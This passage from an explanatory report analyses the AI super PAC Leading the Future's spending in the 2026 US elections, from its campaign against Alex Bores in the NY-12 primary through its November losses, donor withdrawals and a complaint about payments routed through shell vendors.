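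When Axios asked Vlasto about the defeat, he did not claim credit and said only that the super PAC would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which advocates for AI safety laws, took this as a sign that Leading the Future knew it had not caused the loss. The super PAC may instead have seen little to celebrate, because the winner had also sponsored the RAISE Act.

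In *Alex Bores* (2026), an article for The Nation published a week before the vote, Bores argued that the race would show every other politician whether anyone could put checks on AI at all. After losing, he said his opponents had instead learned "just how ready people are to push back". Gioino (2026) reported in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* that Bores was still pressing Democrats in September to agree on an AI policy.

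### Did the attacks work?

Observers disagreed about whether Leading the Future had won. NOTUS counted the primary among the group's first victories in a competitive race, while *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026), a repost of an article in The Verge, called it a draw. Calvin argued that the attacks had backfired, telling Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the group got involved and that the backlash had carried him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress.

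Axios cites no poll for the single-digit figure, and the polls in the table below all date from after the attacks began. Several come from interested parties. Conway's campaign commissioned the poll in GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026), and the two AI networks shared their own polls with Transformer for *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. The others are Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026), a poll in Honan's *Polling Results* (2026) for a group campaigning to rebuild Penn Station, one by Emerson College Polling (2026), and the Siena Research Institute's survey of voters aged 50 and over for AARP (2026).

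| Poll, 2026 | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQR, Feb. 25 to March 2 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
| Leading the Future, published in March | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% | not given |
| Public First Action, published in March | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | not given |
| Hart Research Associates, March | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% | 28% |
| Honan, April | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% | 23% |
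| Emerson College Polling, May 16 to 17 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
| AARP, aged 50 and over, May 27 to June 1 | 21% | 32% | 9% | 13% | 21% |
| Result, June 23 | 35% | 39% | 11% | 6% | |

Bores gained support while he was under attack, and he said the ads were helping voters learn his name, according to West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress*. In the Hart poll, he led Lasher by 38% to 24% among voters who knew all four main candidates, which suggests that he had much to gain from becoming better known. However, people who can recognise four candidates three months before a primary follow politics closely and may have preferred him anyway.

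Lasher's rise is a bigger problem for Calvin's argument, because he gained at least as much as Bores in most of these comparisons without any AI super PAC attacking him. Both men gained support as Schlossberg and Conway lost it, which could have happened without the ads. The attacks may still have helped Bores indirectly by giving Larsen and the Public First network a reason to spend so much defending him.

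It is just as hard to show that the attacks defeated him. An Emerson poll in mid-May had Lasher two points ahead, with a third of voters undecided. Both sides then spent most of their money, and Lasher won by four points. That two-point change is too small for such polls to detect. Think Big's ads may have lost Bores votes that the ads supporting him won back. Even a small effect could have decided the race, since about 2,150 voters switching from Lasher to Bores would have reversed the election-night count.

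Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler endorsed him on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026), and Hochul and Bloomberg also backed him. Two polls in the weeks after Nadler's endorsement still had him at 11% or lower, but prediction markets already made him the clear favourite in early March, before most of the advertising. He later led comfortably among older voters, who tend to turn out in primaries. This evidence fits the view that Nadler's support and Bloomberg's money mattered most, though it cannot separate their effects from Lasher's own appeal.

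AI itself may have changed few votes. Rogelberg cites a national survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other. Brad Carson of Public First had told NOTUS that his side had "85% of the public sentiment", but people can favour regulation without basing their vote on it. When The New Yorker informally canvassed the district, residents were as concerned about affordability, Israel, Trump and the direction of the Democratic Party as they were about AI, according to Nguyen. The national ranking may not hold in a district where AI ads had run for six months. If it does, Bores's record on AI could win him only a limited number of votes, and Think Big had good reason to talk about ICE instead.

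A single race cannot show which of these explanations is right. Voters across the district saw the same contest, so there is no comparable group that missed the attacks. The heaviest spending for and against Bores also came in the same few weeks. A reliable poll from before November 2025 would show how far he rose after the group targeted him, but not how much of that rise the attacks caused.

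## The group's other races, from the spring primaries to the November election

By early July 2026, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates and campaigned against Bores. Outside the Bores race, it mostly bought advertising for congressional candidates it supported, usually in seats their party was almost certain to hold.

### Choosing candidates

American Mission, the group's committee for Republican races, publicly states that it backs Republicans who champion a "pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" and opposes those who do not. Think Big, its committee for Democratic races, says the same about Democrats. The Campaign Legal Center (2026) attached both statements to a complaint it filed against the two committees in May.

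In February the network planned to spend $5 million in Texas's Republican primaries, according to a Punchbowl News report cited in the complaint. It backed Chris Gober, a lawyer who had represented Elon Musk in connection with DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. Gober won the nomination in the 10th District and faced the Democrat Caitlin Rourk in November. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by mid-March American Mission accounted for more than three-quarters of AI-related PAC spending in the state's congressional races, and that the network had supported only Republicans there.

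In Illinois the group backed Jesse Jackson Jr., a former Democratic congressman trying to return to the House after serving a prison sentence for misusing campaign funds. He lost, but his past gave voters reasons to reject him that had nothing to do with AI, so his defeat is weak evidence of whether the group's support helps candidates.

None of the three Democrats whom the group endorsed in May had lost by early July, when Jackson was still its only defeated candidate. Its best-funded Democratic ally was probably Ritchie Torres, who represents part of the Bronx. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found that Torres was the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million from pro-AI groups. White, in *Election results*, puts his super PAC support at $2.84 million, but that includes cryptocurrency money. All but $5,000 of that total came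 during the primary, the only stage at which he could realistically have lost. He kept his seat in November.

Pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October, according to Rouhandeh. The Democratic figure probably includes much of the $8.2 million that Think Big spent against Bores. If so, the network helped the two parties less equally than its two matching committees suggest.

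Leading the Future and its rival Public First spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their television and digital ads "largely avoided" AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). This fits the Fairshake method, but candidates who win with the help of such ads have no mandate from voters to change AI policy, even though they know who paid for the ads.

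### What the win rate measures

By early July, 25 of the group's 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to run. The group had won 96% of the 26 decided races. Counting Bores's defeat as another success makes its record 26 of 27, also 96%.

Public First had a similar record, having backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's. Voters' views on AI are unlikely to explain why two networks with opposing aims each won over 90% of their races. It is more likely that both mainly chose candidates who were going to win anyway.

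Molly White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which a super PAC puts fairly small sums behind near-certain winners to reward loyalty and raise its success rate. Her best figures for it come from the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake, for which Vlasto is also a spokesman. Fairshake claimed success in 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races in which Fairshake's candidate was the favourite from the competitive ones.

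| Network and races counted | Won | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, primaries decided by early July | 25 of 26 | 96% |
| Public First, races decided by early July | 10 of 11 | 91% |
| Fairshake (cryptocurrency), its candidate the favourite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Fairshake (cryptocurrency), competitive races | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Leading the Future, competitive November races it had funded by October 26 | 0 of 1 | 0% |

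The Fairshake rows show that a super PAC can have a success rate above 90% and still win little more than half of its close races. They do not measure Leading the Future's performance. The last row covers only one race, so it cannot support a general conclusion about the group's power either.

The 26 primaries are hard to sort in the same way because White's tracker treats a race as competitive if forecasters rate the general election a toss-up or leaning to one party. Under that rule NY-12 was safe in November, although its primary had been close. Sledge found that the two AI networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, most of it where the outcome was in doubt. But 42% of that money went to NY-12 alone. The group spent far less on its many other primary wins, so they are weak evidence that its money mattered.

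### The general election

Leading the Future held back in the general election, although Axios had suggested in July, when the group still had $31 million available, that its biggest spending might lie ahead. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on general election races, according to The Intercept's analysis of FEC records, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Only 31% of that, about $2.3 million, had gone to competitive races, and one candidate, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, accounted for all of it.

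The Intercept also reported that 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. That is lower than the 31% figure because it covers both networks and includes their primary spending in the total, so the 31% figure better shows how Leading the Future approached November.

Leading the Future ended up spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to a WIRED report cited by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The group had spent almost as much against Bores in one primary.

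The network spent some of its safe-seat money on unlikely allies, including $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) took this spending as a sign that the group had strayed from its original mission. The group may also have wanted a hearing from a congressman who would be in office with or without its help.

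The network's money gave Graham's opponents a line of attack. She had taken the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July, and in an August debate she said, "We need to build data centers." Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, a doctor, built a website around the nickname "Data Center Darline". A group supporting Andrews then ran an ad telling voters that data centers were "bankrolling" Graham's campaign, Rouhandeh reported.

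A New York Times/Siena poll published on October 28 had Andrews and Graham tied at 48% in a state that normally elects Republicans, and Andrews won. According to Stan, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham. White (2026), writing the morning after the vote in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives a total of nearly $4.1 million for the primary runoff and general election. White may have left out some of the money from Building the Future, the network's data center committee, which had spent $400,000 on Graham by mid-October.

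Laurie Buckhout, another of the network's candidates, lost after the network had stopped spending on her. American Mission and its sister committees spent $509,000 on her in the Republican primary for North Carolina's 1st District. She won the nomination, which counts as a success in the group's primary record. In the general election, Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 against her, and the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, won re-election.

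Many reports of the results grouped AI with cryptocurrency. The two industries' super PACs spent about $250 million, roughly $170 million from cryptocurrency groups and $79 million from AI groups on all sides. White found that their candidates had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The largest loss by far was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate despite $64 million in cryptocurrency spending against him and for his opponent. That defeat was awkward for Vlasto because it was Fairshake's, but it was not a Leading the Future race.

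### Donors pull back

Leading the Future raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026 but reported no new donations in the third. The network still had $34 million in cash according to The Intercept, as cited in Bot Mutiny, or over $20 million according to Hashim and Irwin. The two figures may cover different committees.

Greg Brockman had meanwhile withdrawn a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, according to a Semafor report that Hashim and Irwin cite. This was evidently a second donation, because the $25 million that he and his wife gave in 2025 remained in the network's accounts. Reporting by Transformer, Hashim and Irwin's publication, reportedly helped provoke the backlash.

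Ron Conway, the Democratic donor who had broken with Fairshake in 2024, also turned against the group. Jay Carney, who works for Conway, told Politico that Conway regretted giving it money. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, as Stan reported. Altman had not funded the group, but his remark undercut a campaign that OpenAI's president had helped fund.

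The group finished the election with just over $20 million unspent, about twice what it had put into the general election, so a shortage of cash does not explain its caution in the autumn. The withdrawals probably damaged its reputation among politicians more than its finances. Public First quickly drew attention to them, and its spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, told The Intercept that Leading the Future's "biggest backers are walking away".

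### Why its candidates lost

Public anger about data centers is the most common explanation. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day, according to Stan. Gallup had found that seven in ten Americans opposed building them in their own area. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits this anger with helping Democrats win key races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

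The money itself may also have put voters off. Data for Progress polled over 3,000 likely voters in three Midwestern states, according to Bot Mutiny, and about three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had helped. Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll, and people often overstate how much one fact would change their vote. Most voters also never learn which super PAC paid for an ad, but in South Carolina, Andrews and her allies made sure voters heard who had paid.

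The national swing to the Democrats explains at least as much. Republicans also lost Senate races in Texas, Kansas, Iowa and Maine, where Leading the Future was not a major spender. Graham's defeat in another Republican state fits that pattern. In a Fortune tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either side of the AI dispute had lost. The Public First network had spent $960,000 supporting one of them, Rhett Marques in Alabama, in his primary. If voters were punishing only candidates backed by the AI industry's deregulatory wing, Public First's Republicans should have done better.

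These two explanations overlap, because anger about data centers may have helped cause the swing. Graham's race is not enough to tell them apart. Comparing Republicans in similar seats who differed mainly in their views on data centers would help, but the group funded too few competitive races for that comparison.

Rival spending probably mattered less. Public First had spent only $1.1 million on general election races by October 26. Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against the network's candidates by mid-October, and Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that attacked Republicans' records on AI, announced $4 million. Guardrails Alliance may have hurt Buckhout, but she was also a Republican challenging an incumbent in a strong Democratic year.

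The preference for safe seats explains why the group influenced so few results, but it doesn't explain why Graham lost. The group may have avoided close races because its support had become a liability, as Claypool suggests, or because it had always wanted allies who were certain to be in Congress. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment, so the published explanations come from observers and rivals. Hashim, who is critical of the group, thinks its deeper mistake was to back preemption without an equivalent federal standard just as a series of AI incidents was increasing public demand for regulation. However, Vlasto's stated position had always included a national framework.

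### Complaints about disclosure and paid promotion

The most serious formal complaint concerns how the party committees pay for their advertising. Federal law requires a super PAC to report who receives its money. On May 5, 2026, the Campaign Legal Center alleged that Think Big and American Mission had hidden who received theirs by paying two shell companies, both registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025.

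Think Big had paid Lantern Production Consultants 96.8% of the $6.7 million it spent, and American Mission had paid Summit Ridge Media Group about 94% of its $4.4 million. Both vendors listed mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and neither had a website. Summit Ridge's reported services ranged from television ads and text messages to banking fees. Its only other known political client was American Mission Florida, the network's state committee, which supported Byron Donalds for governor.

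The legal question is whether these companies are real contractors, independent of the super PACs. If they only pass payments along, the committees must name the firms that did the work. The Campaign Legal Center's evidence is circumstantial but strong, since an ordinary media firm would want other customers and a way for them to find it. The center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that consultants may not want their names attached to a bipartisan network because they face pressure to work for only one party. If so, the arrangement would be a side effect of the bipartisan design that put Vlasto and Moffatt in charge together.

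The complaint names Vlasto in his official capacity as Think Big's treasurer, the officer responsible for its reports. Leading the Future told WIRED that its tactics were legal, according to Bot Mutiny. It kept using the companies, and by late October more than $30 million had gone through them.

No regulator had ruled on the matter by then, because the FEC lacked the four commissioners it needs for a quorum. It had been without one since May 1, 2025. Without a quorum, the FEC cannot investigate suspected violations or issue fines, as NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) explains. The commission's chair, Shana Broussard, urged the Trump administration and the Senate to fill the seats in her *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026). The commission still lacked a quorum in the last week of October, so voters went to the polls without a ruling.

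WIRED reported in May that Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, was paying lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry and present Chinese AI as a threat. The Campaign Legal Center cites the report as background but does not allege that the payments broke the law. The payments make the nonprofit's secrecy about its donors more important, because followers may not recognise a post as political advertising, and those who do cannot find out who funded it.

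### Plans for 2028

Before the vote, Hashim predicted in an article with Irwin that the group and its remaining donors would regroup around "a new, likely much more partisan, plan for 2028". This was a critic's guess, and neither Vlasto nor Moffatt had put forward such a plan. A more partisan network would suit donors who already favour Republicans, but it would weaken the case for keeping a Democratic strategist as one of the group's two leaders. It would also make a national AI law harder to win from a Democratic Congress. The remaining $20 million is enough to keep the group running into the next campaign, whether or not it becomes more partisan.
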